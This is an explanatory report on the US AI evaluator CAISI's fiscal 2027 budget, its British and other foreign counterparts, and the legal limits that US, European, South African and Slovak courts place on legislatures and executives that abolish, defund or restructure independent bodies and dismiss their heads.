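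### The money for fiscal 2027

In April 2026, two months before officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models, the administration asked Congress to greatly expand the centre. Its budget request would raise the centre's funding to $27 million and pay for 34 new posts in NIST's AI work, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). About $11 million of the increase was for testing American and foreign systems, and another $5 million was for work that included the "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models".

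NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) give a slightly higher total in *NIST Budget Update*, describing an increase from $11 million to $28 million. Their figure for CAISI includes the whole $17 million increase requested for NIST's AI work, while the committee's figure leaves out about $0.9 million for adjustments to existing costs.

Twenty-six outside organizations also asked House appropriators in April to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. They included Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and several AI safety groups, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published their letter (ARI, 2026). OpenAI has asked policymakers for the same thing. In July, six weeks after the publication halt, Kratsios told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported.

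The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would allow CAISI up to $15 million, less than the president requested.

| | CAISI | NIST in total |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, as enacted | up to $10 million | $1,847 million |
| Fiscal 2027, president's request | $27–28 million | $854 million |
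| Fiscal 2027, House committee's bill | up to $15 million | $1,300 million |

The House bill's cut to NIST is less severe than the total suggests, because $389 million of the $547 million would come from one-off projects chosen by members of Congress, which received $663 million in fiscal 2026. NIST's laboratory budget matters more for CAISI. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* puts it at $725 million, which is $119 million less than in fiscal 2026 and $4 million less than the president requested. CAISI's funding would therefore grow while the laboratory budget shrank, with the money coming from other fields. The president's request would also expand CAISI while cutting $28 million from quantum research and $19 million from biotechnology. Because CAISI depends on NIST for computers, lawyers and administrators, it might gain less than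 its own budget line suggests.

The House bill would give $450 million, an increase of $215 million, to the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls. The department used these controls against Mythos and Fable. The increase alone is more than 14 times the most that CAISI could receive.

Senate Appropriations Committee chair Susan Collins released a draft on 12 November. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the fields in which the draft supports research at NIST and two other science agencies.

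None of these figures was law at the start of December. According to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate none. A stopgap law was funding the government at roughly fiscal 2026 levels until 11 December. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reports that Congress will probably pass another. The White House has suggested an extension to 31 March and some Democrats prefer February. If Congress passes nothing, federal agencies face their third funding lapse of the year.

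For CAISI, another stopgap would most likely mean a fourth year with an appropriation of about $10 million. The loan from the government's technology fund currently raises the centre's funding to about $15 million a year. When the loan runs out, funding will fall back to $10 million unless Congress has raised the appropriation by then, and the centre will have less if it must repay the loan from its own budget. An appropriation of $15 million would be a 50% increase, but it would only replace the loan.

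CAISI is more likely to get a larger sum in 2027. Democrats take over both chambers in January, and Patty Murray, who is due to lead the Senate's appropriators, has argued for a short stopgap that leaves the decisions to the new Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, has said she would have supported $100 million for CAISI. But Akin points out that a spending bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a Republican president. The hardest part of the negotiation might well be a condition requiring CAISI to publish, since the president's own budget asked for $27 million and a sum near that should be easier to agree on.

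### Britain and the other institutes

UK AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. Congress later gave the American institute $10 million. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, dropped the word "safety" from UK AISI's name, four months before Lutnick did the same to the American institute, now CAISI. Kyle announced that UK AISI would focus on security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. Parliament had no say in this, and neither did Congress in the American case.

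The two institutes have developed very differently since then. Transformer's ratio of British to American funding, almost six to one, counts CAISI's loan and implies a British budget of a little under $90 million. The Associated Press's ratio, about eight to one, excludes the loan and implies about $80 million, so the two sources nearly agree on Britain's budget.

UK AISI has a larger staff and still has nearly twice as much money per employee. It can spend some of that money on computing power and on salaries closer to what AI companies pay, the two things evaluators have most trouble affording.

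Money can't be the whole explanation for the difference in published findings, because CAISI also had $10 million in 2025 and published findings that year. The Kimi K3 assessment also shows that the two teams can still produce a public report together, under an agreement to share research and testing. Besides money, UK AISI has had a government that let it keep reporting. Its leadership has not been entirely settled either. In September 2025 it got an interim director, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its legal position is no stronger than CAISI's, and a British minister could likewise order it to stop publishing without Parliament's permission.

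Canada, Japan and South Korea each set up a safety institute inside an existing public body in 2024. Canada's is in the federal industry department, with C$50 million over five years. Japan's is in an agency that promotes information technology, and South Korea's is in a state-funded electronics research institute. Unlike the other two countries, South Korea now has a law that provides for a safety institute by name, the AI Basic Act, which has been in force since January 2026. A South Korean government would need the legislature's approval to remove that provision.

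## What may the US Congress lawfully do to an evaluator?

Congress can abolish an agency it created, move it into another department or stop funding it, and it needs no particular reason. The Constitution leaves it to Congress to create most executive branch offices, and forbids the Treasury to pay out money without an appropriation. An evaluator therefore has no constitutional right to exist or to be funded. The limits that courts enforce mostly concern how Congress acts. Judges developed them to protect the president and individual citizens, so any protection they give an evaluator is incidental.

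### Why no statute can protect an evaluator for good

One Congress cannot bind the next, so supporters of an evaluator cannot protect it with a law that later Congresses could not repeal. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted this principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810). Without it, a majority that had lost an election could go on governing through laws its successors could not change. If an AI statute required a two-thirds vote for its own repeal, a later Congress could remove that requirement by an ordinary majority and then repeal the rest.

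*Fletcher* also contains the main exception. Georgia's legislature had sold a tract of land in a deal involving widespread bribery, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. The Court held that Georgia could not take the land from people who had since bought it in good faith, so rights acquired under a law can remain valid after its repeal. If Congress closed an evaluator, the government might owe compensation to the evaluator's landlord or computer supplier, but it would not have to keep the evaluator open.

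Congress has even abolished the posts of federal judges, who have far stronger constitutional protection than any evaluator. Judges keep their offices "during good behaviour", and Congress can't cut their pay while they serve. In February 1801 the outgoing Federalist majority passed a Judiciary Act that created 16 circuit judgeships, and President John Adams filled them in his last weeks in office. Thomas Jefferson's party then took power and repealed the Act in March 1802. The judges lost their posts and salaries, though nobody had accused them of misconduct. Supporters of the repeal argued that Congress was not dismissing any judges, only abolishing their courts. Congress also cancelled the Supreme Court's next term, so the justices could not hear a challenge until 1803.

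The challenge came from a private debt case in which John Laird had won a judgment against Hugh Stuart in one of the new courts. After the repeal, Congress moved the case to an older type of court that it had restored. Stuart objected that Congress could not transfer the case, and that Supreme Court justices could not sit on the restored court without a separate appointment. In *Stuart v. Laird* (1803) the Court rejected both objections. Justice William Paterson wrote that Congress may set up lower courts as it thinks proper and move cases between them, and that the justices had been sitting as circuit judges for too long for anyone to object now.

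The Court did not decide whether Congress could deprive the 16 judges of their posts, so the case supports the repeal less directly than is commonly thought. Later Congresses have been more careful. When Congress abolished the Commerce Court in 1913, it kept that court's judges on as circuit judges. But the doubt about removing judges this way exists only because the Constitution gives them tenure, which it does not give to the head of an AI evaluator.

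If the law that creates an evaluator has an end date, opponents can close the evaluator by blocking renewal, without a repeal. The best-known American example, which Chief Justice John Roberts recounts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), is the Second Bank of the United States, an early central bank. Its predecessor had closed in 1811 after Congress let the charter expire. Private stockholders chose 20 of the Second Bank's 25 directors, which gave it more formal independence than almost any public body has today. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to extend its charter, and after the charter expired the country had no central bank for almost 80 years. Roberts writes that the bank's independence "was to prove its downfall", because Jackson objected to a national bank that he could not control.

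### Controlling an evaluator without passing a law

Congress can change the legal position of people outside it only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. The leading case is *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student from Kenya who had overstayed his visa, but the statute let either chamber of Congress overrule such decisions. The House did so in December 1975 by a resolution that went neither to the Senate nor to the president. The Supreme Court held that this "legislative veto" was unconstitutional. Congress had written nearly 300 such vetoes into law over the previous 50 years.

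A law that let a House committee block an AI evaluation before publication would fail for the same reason. The committee could still hold hearings, demand documents and threaten to cut the evaluator's next budget, which may be just as effective at stopping publication.

*Chadha* may also weaken the fiscal 2026 rule against cutting programmes such as CAISI without congressional approval. If approval means a committee's consent rather than a new law, the committee's refusal probably has no legal force. Agencies usually comply with such rules anyway, because the same committee writes their next budget.

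Congress also cannot dismiss executive officials itself, except by impeachment. A 1985 law set yearly limits on the federal deficit and required the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, to calculate spending cuts that the president then had to carry out. The president appoints the Comptroller General, but Congress can remove that official for listed reasons by a joint resolution. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Court struck down the arrangement because Congress may not keep a power to dismiss someone who executes the law. Congress had never used the power, but the justices thought its existence was enough, since officials have reason to obey whoever can dismiss them.

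*Bowsher* bars Congress from reserving a power to fire CAISI's director, but not from closing CAISI. The Supreme Court has not settled whether Congress may abolish an office and immediately recreate it to remove the person in it. Congress tried this in 1973 with the top two posts in the White House budget office, which it wanted to refill with the Senate's consent. President Nixon vetoed the bill as an unconstitutional way to remove two serving officials, and Congress failed to override the veto. A year later, it passed a law that required Senate confirmation for future directors only. *Bowsher* strengthens Nixon's argument.

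Some state courts may treat this kind of abolition as a sham and leave the original holder in place if the new office has much the same duties as the old one. They apply this rule most readily when a local government abolishes a civil servant's job, and are more reluctant to examine a state legislature's motives.

Such a ruling can put the judges' own jobs at risk, as it did in North Carolina. In 1899 a new legislative majority abolished the post of Theophilus White, who inspected the state's shellfish industry, and gave the work to a new commission. The state supreme court ruled that White's office still existed in substance and ordered the treasurer to pay his salary. The state's House of Representatives impeached two of the justices over that order in 1901. The state senate acquitted them, but in 1903 the court, which by then had new members, overruled the old precedent it had relied on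 in White's case.

### Punishing people by cutting their pay

In 1943 Congressman Martin Dies denounced 39 federal employees as radicals. An appropriations subcommittee questioned some of them in secret and judged three unfit for government work: Goodwin Watson, William Dodd Jr. and Robert Morss Lovett. Congress then attached a rider to a spending bill that barred paying the three a federal salary after 15 November 1943 unless the president reappointed them and the Senate agreed. President Roosevelt called the rider unconstitutional but signed the bill because the war effort needed the money.

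The three kept working for a time without pay and sued for their wages. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946) the Court ruled that the rider was an unconstitutional bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people without a trial. The punishment was a permanent bar from government service.

If Congress stopped the salary of a named CAISI scientist after an unwelcome report, that person would have a good case under *Lovett*. A rider that defunded the whole testing team would probably survive a legal challenge. Congress seldom needs to name people to get rid of them, so the ruling gives an evaluator little protection, although it may discourage attacks on named individuals. Since 2017 the House has twice revived an old rule that allows amendments cutting the pay of particular officials, but *Lovett* would still apply to any such cut that became law.

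Organisations have had less success with the argument. In 2009 Congress barred federal money for ACORN, a network of community groups, after activists secretly filmed its staff appearing to help people break the law. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the ban was not a punishment, partly because ACORN got only about a tenth of its income from the government. Congress might therefore be able to forbid agencies to hire a named AI auditing firm, at least if it could give a plausible reason other than punishment.

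Congress would find it much harder to stop that firm from publishing. The First Amendment protects a private auditor that reports test results it obtained lawfully, though a narrow ban, such as one on publishing instructions for a weapon, might be upheld. CAISI has no such protection, because the government may decide what its own agencies publish. A rider forbidding CAISI to publish evaluations of unreleased models would most likely be lawful.

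### Can Congress protect an evaluator's head from the president?

Until June 2026, Congress could bar the president from firing the leaders of many agencies without cause. The Supreme Court had upheld this limit for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025 President Trump nevertheless dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner. He wrote that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse her of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only grounds for removal in the statute.

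In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with Trump. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, and that officials who exercise it act on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues in federal court. Roberts counted each of these as executive power, found the commissioners' protection from dismissal unconstitutional, and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

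According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that the Constitution mentions removing executive officials only by impeachment, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. Roberts replied that the First Congress debated in 1789 who could dismiss the heads of the first departments and settled on the president. He also argued that an agency freed from the president is still subject to politics, because Congress's influence over it tends to grow. That is a fair warning for anyone who hopes a statute alone would make an AI evaluator independent, but it is a weak argument for giving the president complete control. A body that two rival branches can influence may still be freer than one that answers to a single person.

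*Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, had the opposite outcome. In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before taking office. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". The U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while the litigation continued. It held that courts can review the president's reasons, and that Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. A social media post that read "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not meet that standard.

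The majority also upheld the Federal Reserve's for-cause protection, because the early national banks had been independent of the president too. It did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong or fully define "cause", and Trump may try again with a proper procedure. In dissent, Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Her point is hard to dispute, because the Federal Reserve regulates private banks, which looks very much like the executive power the Court had just assigned to the president.

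An AI evaluator would struggle to use the same exception. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court might look for a precedent from the founding era before it accepts protection from dismissal for other officials. The closest precedent for testing new technology may be the board that examined patent applications from 1790, but the president could dismiss all three of its members, who were cabinet officers. Placing an evaluator inside the Federal Reserve would also be legally risky, because Roberts declined in a footnote to approve giving the Fed new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

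*Cook* also matters to people who draft AI bills, because a fixed term does not protect an official unless the law also restricts dismissal. Without that restriction, an official with a five-year term must leave after five years at the latest, and the president may dismiss them at any time before then.

### What the rulings mean for different evaluators

If Congress created a commission with power to demand unreleased models, forbid their deployment and fine developers, the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will under *Slaughter*. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties, which is almost all this commission would do. The ruling matters less for the American AI Security Act, because the National Security Agency, which would review models under that bill, already answers to the president.

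If Congress wrote for-cause protection into the commission's statute, a court would probably strike down the protection and leave the rest in force, as the Supreme Court has done in similar cases. The commission would keep its power over developers, but the president would control it, even if legislators had agreed to that power only because the commission would be independent. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, worried about the same result at existing agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes his point that Congress might need enough votes to override a veto to take those powers back, since few presidents would sign a bill giving them up.

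Whether Congress may protect the head of a purely advisory evaluator from dismissal is a harder question. CAISI makes no binding rules and punishes nobody. The U.S. Supreme Court left open how far executive power extends, and cited an earlier ruling that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may merely help Congress to legislate. Lawyers for a CAISI director with such protection could use both points in the director's defence. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, signs agreements with companies on the government's behalf and advises other executive agencies, so a court would probably regard it as part of the executive branch whatever its tasks were.

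CAISI's director might have a second argument. Many lower-ranking officials, called inferior officers, answer to a department head rather than directly to the president. The Supreme Court has twice allowed Congress to restrict the dismissal of some of them. *Slaughter* did not expressly overrule those decisions, though the Congressional Research Service thinks it puts them in doubt. Courts might strike down for-cause protection for the director, but Congress would lose fairly little by trying if the rest of the statute survived.

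Third, Congress could put the evaluator in the legislative branch, alongside the GAO. Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. In *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn reads the opinion as leaving open the possibility of legislative-branch agencies, although Roberts does not discuss them by name. Such an evaluator could test models that developers supplied and report to Congress, but under *Bowsher* it could not enforce safety rules. Congress can demand evidence from companies for its own inquiries and could perhaps let the evaluator help, but permanently requiring developers to submit every new model would look more like law enforcement.

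Even there, the president may try to intervene. In May 2025 the administration dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress. A day earlier the office had released a report on the use of copyrighted works to train AI, and parts of the report were unwelcome to AI companies. The timing doesn't prove that the report was the reason for the dismissal. A federal appeals court let Perlmutter stay in office during the litigation, and the Supreme Court left that order in place without ruling on the merits. The Copyright Office also has regulatory powers, so there would be a stronger argument that an evaluator belongs to Congress if it only tested and reported.

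A legislative-branch evaluator would be safer from the president but more exposed to Congress, which would control its mandate and funding.

### When the president withholds the money

A president who dislikes an evaluator might also refuse to spend what Congress has provided, which lawyers call impoundment. Nixon impounded funds on a large scale. In *Train v. City of New York* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled that his administration could not hold back sewage-treatment money that Congress had told it to distribute. By then Congress had passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974.

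Under the Act, the president may delay spending for limited reasons, such as savings from greater efficiency, but not because of a policy disagreement. To cancel the spending, the president must ask Congress to rescind the money. The administration may then withhold it for 45 days while Congress is in session, but must release it if Congress hasn't passed a law approving the cancellation by then.

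This protection is weakest near the end of the fiscal year. On 29 August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, much of which would expire on 30 September unless the government committed it first. The 45 days for Congress to consider the request would end after that date, so Congress could defeat the request only by acting before then. Critics call this tactic a pocket rescission, and the GAO regards it as illegal.

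A federal judge ordered the administration to spend the money. On 26 September 2025 the Supreme Court suspended that order for about $4 billion of the money, with three justices dissenting. The majority thought the Act probably bars aid groups from bringing this kind of suit to enforce appropriations. This view was preliminary, and the Court did not decide that the withholding itself was lawful. But the money was due to expire four days later, so the preliminary ruling decided most of what mattered to the groups.

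If the intended recipients of the money can't sue, enforcement depends mainly on the Comptroller General, who may sue the administration under the Act. In the Act's first 50 years, a Comptroller General sued only once, in 1975, and dropped the case when the government released the funds. A new suit would also face a constitutional objection, because the Comptroller General works for Congress and the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Slaughter* that discretion over whether to seek relief in court is at the core of executive power. The Act has not changed since these rulings, but it is unclear who can make a president follow it.

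A pocket rescission works only against money that is about to expire, so Congress can protect an evaluator by making its appropriation available until spent. CAISI is vulnerable in a different way, because its appropriation of "up to" $10 million is part of NIST's larger budget. NIST could arguably spend less on CAISI and more on something else without withholding any money overall. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) the Supreme Court refused to review a similar choice by the Indian Health Service, which had closed a programme for disabled children that it funded from a general appropriation. The fiscal 2026 limits on cutting programmes give CAISI some protection, but a firm minimum in the spending law would protect it more.

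The Act also gives a president and a narrow congressional majority a lawful way to defund an evaluator. The Senate can approve the president's rescission requests by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $9 billion this way, including $1.1 billion for public broadcasting. A minority party that bargains for an evaluator's budget in the yearly spending bill might therefore see the majority cancel the money a few months later.

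### The plan to abolish the audit regulator

The Senate can also avoid the 60-vote requirement through reconciliation, a procedure for bills on taxes and spending. In 2025 Republicans tried to use it against the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit publicly traded companies. Congress created the board in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Most of its budget comes from fees on companies and broker-dealers rather than yearly appropriations.

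The House passed the plan to eliminate the PCAOB on 22 May, by 215 votes to 214, as part of Trump's tax and spending package. Flook (2025, *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate*) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have taken over the board's duties within a year but could not have collected its fees. The Senate Banking Committee's version further restricted the SEC's ability to pay for the work. The SEC had asked for up to $100 million for the new duties, a quarter of the board's budget. The law would still have required inspections of auditors, but the SEC would have had far less money to carry them out.

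Under the Senate's Byrd rule, senators can object to parts of a reconciliation bill whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to a change of policy. Keeping those parts then takes 60 votes. A group of academics and former board members made this objection in a 4 June letter to committee leaders, *Dismantling the PCAOB Through Reconciliation Violates the Byrd Rule* (2025). The Senate's parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, who advises on its rules, agreed on 19 June. She found that the plan changed policy, not the budget, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*. A week later the committee released a new draft without the plan, as Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Escapes GOP Bid to Scrap the Enron-era Agency* (2025) reported.

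An AI evaluator with its own statute would probably have the same defence against abolition or merger through a budget bill. The defence is weaker against a funding cut. MacDonough also rejected a measure to defund the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Banking Dive reported, but the final law still nearly halved the limit on that bureau's funding. The Byrd rule is also a Senate rule, not a constitutional one, so a determined majority could override the parliamentarian's advice.

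Congress did not abolish the PCAOB, but the SEC, which supervises it, could change it without a new law. The SEC cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million and reduced the chair's pay by 52% and other members' pay by 42%, according to CFO Dive. It also appointed a new chair and three new members, although JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that such changes are common under a new administration. The SEC could once dismiss board members only for cause. The Supreme Court removed that restriction in 2010 but left the board in place, and Roberts relied on that decision, among others, in *Slaughter*.

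## What limits have courts outside the United States set?

British judges have less power than American ones to stop a legislature from interfering with an evaluator. Under the doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty, Parliament can make or repeal any law, and no court may set aside an Act of Parliament. Parliament could pass a statute establishing UK AISI one year and repeal it the next. It could also pass an Act that stopped the salary of a named scientist, which Congress probably could not do under the *Lovett* ruling.

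British judges read unclear wording in an Act in favour of basic rights. Under the Human Rights Act 1998 they can also declare that a law violates those rights, but the law stays in force until Parliament or ministers change it. In *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005), some of the judges suggested that they might refuse to apply an Act that abolished judicial review, which would be a much more serious step than closing an AI evaluator.

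Ministers are easier to challenge in court than Parliament. Parliament had enacted a compensation scheme for victims of crime, but the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, had not brought it into force, and in 1994 he introduced a cheaper one instead. In the *Fire Brigades Union* case (1995), the House of Lords ruled by three votes to two that a minister could not defeat Parliament's scheme this way. Parliament then passed a new law that allowed a cheaper scheme. If UK AISI were established by statute, this ruling would make it harder for a technology secretary to wind it down without going to Parliament.

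Courts in other countries can do more when a higher law binds the legislature. Many constitutional courts can suspend or strike down a statute. European Union law takes priority over member states' national laws, and the Court of Justice in Luxembourg can find that a state has broken it. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU body, can find a violation and award money but can't annul a national law. Brexit took Britain out of the Luxembourg court's reach, but people can still bring cases against Britain in Strasbourg.

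### Replacing the office to end the term

Hungary's parliament elected András Jóri as data protection commissioner in 2008 for six years, and the law at the time allowed removal only for a breach of duty or another serious reason, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary violates EU law on ending data protection ombudsman's contract*. Under the country's new constitution, a new authority replaced his post on 1 January 2012, ending his term almost three years early. The president appointed Attila Péterfalvi to head the new authority.

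The European Commission sued Hungary for ending its data protection supervisor's term early when it reorganised the office. A 1995 EU directive required data protection authorities to act "with complete independence". Hungary replied that it had changed the whole institutional model, not just the person in charge. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a state may change the model, but held that it must still let the supervisor serve the full term. If a government could end a term by reorganising the office, every supervisor would work under that threat and might defer to the government to avoid removal.

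The Court did not ask whether Hungary wanted to remove Jóri in particular. This helps dismissed officials a great deal, because a government can nearly always find an administrative reason for a reorganisation, and an official would struggle to prove it was a pretext.

"Complete independence" is a demanding standard. According to the law professor Steve Peers (2014), Austria had already lost a case because its data protection authority was formally part of the civil service, which could make it appear partial. UK AISI and CAISI would almost certainly fail the same test because they are units inside ministries, but no EU law applies it to them.

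Hungary asked the Court to limit the effects of the judgment in time, and the Court refused. Privacy Laws & Business inferred in *The EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal* that Jóri should get the job back. Instead, the government settled with Jóri, apologising and paying compensation, and Péterfalvi stayed in office.

### Merging regulators

In 2013 Spain merged its competition authority with the regulators of telecommunications, energy and several other industries. The competition authority had been among the most active in the world. It imposed more than €450 million in fines in roughly its last year, according to *Towards a higher degree of independence of competition authorities* (Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich, 2017). Bernardo Lorenzo, the chairman of the telecommunications regulator, and Xabier Ormaetxea Garai, a member of its board, lost their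 posts in the merger, and both sued. Lorenzo's six-year term would have run to 2017 (Competition Policy International, 2016).

Spain's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a merger of regulators justified dismissing two of their leaders early. EU telecommunications law allowed a state to dismiss a regulator's leaders early only if they no longer met conditions set in advance by national law. In *Ormaetxea Garai* (2016), the Court ruled that Spain could merge its regulators if the new body was as competent, impartial and independent as EU law required. But the merger alone did not justify ending the two men's terms, because Spain had no rules to ensure that such dismissals would not compromise the regulator's independence.

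The Court left the remedy to the Spanish judges and did not order Spain to undo the merger. By then Lorenzo had less than a year of the original term left, so reinstatement could not have lasted long.

If the same rule covered an AI evaluator, a government could merge the evaluator into a large technology regulator as long as the evaluator's head kept a suitable post until the end of their term. The rule would protect the testers much less, because the head of the merged body would control their work and budget.

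### A judge who criticised the government

András Baka, a former judge at the Strasbourg court, became president of Hungary's Supreme Court in 2009 for a six-year term. In 2010 and 2011 he publicly criticised several of the government's plans for the courts, including a lower retirement age that would force many judges out. Parliament then renamed the Supreme Court the Kúria and ended his presidency on 1 January 2012, three and a half years early. It also required the new president to have at least five years' experience as a judge in Hungary. Baka's 17 years in Strasbourg did not count, so he could not apply for the new post.

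In *Baka v. Hungary* (2016), the Hungarian government told the European Court of Human Rights that the job had changed because the president of the Kúria would no longer run the whole court system's administration. The Grand Chamber, which hears the court's most important cases, was not convinced. In July 2011, the government had assured the Venice Commission, an advisory body of constitutional lawyers, that it would not use the new constitution to cut terms short unduly. The proposals to remove Baka appeared that November, within weeks of Baka's critical speech in parliament. Nobody had questioned Baka's competence. The judges thought this evidence strong enough to require the government to prove that it had a reason other than Baka's criticism, and the government could not.

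The court held by 15 votes to 2 that Hungary had violated Baka's freedom of expression and right of access to a court. No Hungarian court could review his dismissal because parliament had written it into constitutional law. The court also worried that the dismissal would make other judges afraid to speak up. It awarded Baka €70,000 in damages and €30,000 in costs. By the time of the judgment, his term would have been over for a year, and someone else was running the Kúria.

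If Britain abolished the post of an AI evaluator's director after an unwelcome public warning, the director might try a similar claim in Strasbourg, but it would be weaker. The court gave great weight to Baka's duty, as Hungary's most senior judge, to comment on judicial reforms, while civil servants generally owe their employer loyalty and discretion. A test report published by a ministry is also the ministry's statement, not the personal opinion of the scientist who wrote it. *Baka* still shows how an official can prove a hidden motive. A director would want a dated record of each warning, the praise or complaints that followed, and the first mention of a reorganisation.

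### The Scorpions

South Africa's Constitutional Court went further than either European court by examining the replacement body. In 2001 the country set up the Directorate of Special Operations, known as the Scorpions, to investigate organised crime and corruption. It was part of the national prosecution service, and its investigators, analysts and prosecutors worked on cases together. Its targets included the national police commissioner, Jackie Selebi, and Jacob Zuma, a leading politician in the governing African National Congress (ANC).

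The Scorpions had problems, including a bitter rivalry with the police and complaints that they leaked information to the press. A judge-led inquiry still recommended in 2006 that the unit stay in the prosecution service. In December 2007 an ANC conference elected Zuma party leader and resolved to dissolve the unit. Parliament passed the laws to do so, and in 2009 a new police unit, the Hawks, took over the work.

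Hugh Glenister, a businessman, challenged the laws that replaced the Scorpions with the Hawks. In *Glenister v President* (2011) the judges rejected the argument that abolishing the Scorpions was irrational. Parliament had given a lawful reason, and the constitution did not require this particular unit to exist. But Glenister won by five votes to four, because the majority found that the Hawks were not independent enough.

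The constitution does not mention an anti-corruption unit, so the majority inferred the duty to have one. It reasoned that the state must protect people's rights, and that corruption undermines those rights by diverting money and weakening institutions. Under the constitution, courts must also consider international law, and South Africa had ratified treaties that require independent anti-corruption bodies. The majority concluded that the state must have such a body, though Parliament could choose its form.

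It then considered whether a reasonable, well-informed member of the public would trust the Hawks to act without political interference. A committee of ministers could set policy guidelines for the unit, including on which crimes it should pursue. The unit's members had no special protection from dismissal and no guaranteed pay. Chief Justice Sandile Ngcobo, who dissented, agreed that the state needed an independent unit but thought the Hawks had enough protection. The judges disagreed about how much independence is enough, and a court would have the same difficulty with an AI evaluator.

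The court gave Parliament 18 months to fix the law and did not bring back the Scorpions. Parliament amended the law in 2012, and in 2014 the court struck out further provisions, including some that gave the police minister too much power to remove the head of the Hawks. Within weeks, the minister suspended that head, Anwa Dramat, despite the ruling. A High Court judge found the suspension unlawful, but Dramat left in 2015 under a settlement. The prosecution service did not get another permanent corruption unit with its own investigators until 2024.

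Still, Glenister led to stronger protection for the Hawks' leadership in South African law, which compensation could not have done. Anyone challenging a dismissal can now rely on that protection, but Dramat's case suggests that a determined minister can wear an official down even after losing in court.

### Slovakia's whistleblower office

In Slovakia, an employer needs the consent of the Whistleblower Protection Office to dismiss a protected whistleblower, and the office can suspend a dismissal that looks retaliatory. In November 2025, Robert Fico's government proposed replacing the office with one that would also compensate victims of crime. The proposal would end the seven-year terms of the chair, Zuzana Dlugošová, and the deputy chair on 1 January 2026, and the speaker of parliament would name a temporary head. It would also require prosecutors and other authorities to keep reviewing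 whether whistleblowers still deserved protection, including when an employer asked.

Parliament used a fast-track procedure. A government supporter proposed major changes on the evening of 8 December, and the law passed the next day. President Peter Pellegrini vetoed it, but parliament overrode the veto on 12 December. Sixty-three opposition members told the Constitutional Court that the new office would barely differ from the old one and that the law's main aim was to remove Dlugošová. They pointed out that the office had proceedings under way against the interior ministry.

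The court suspended the whole law on 17 December, five days after the final vote and before the law appeared in the official gazette. Its order, *Uznesenie Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky PL. ÚS 19/2025-48* (2025), explains why it acted so quickly. Most laws operate for years, so a court can strike one down later and stop further harm. But a law that abolishes an office has its main effect when it comes into force, and a later ruling may not easily bring the office back. The court had already faced this problem with the public broadcaster, RTVS. The abolition of RTVS took effect on the day the court received the challenge, and the judges decided that suspending the law would no longer restore the old council or director.

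The Slovak court also compared the two mistakes it could make. If it let the law take effect and later struck it down, the rules for whistleblowers and employers would change twice within a short time. If it suspended a law that later turned out to be constitutional, the rules would change only once, though somewhat late. The court acknowledged that a suspension seriously interferes with parliament, but considered it the smaller risk in this case.

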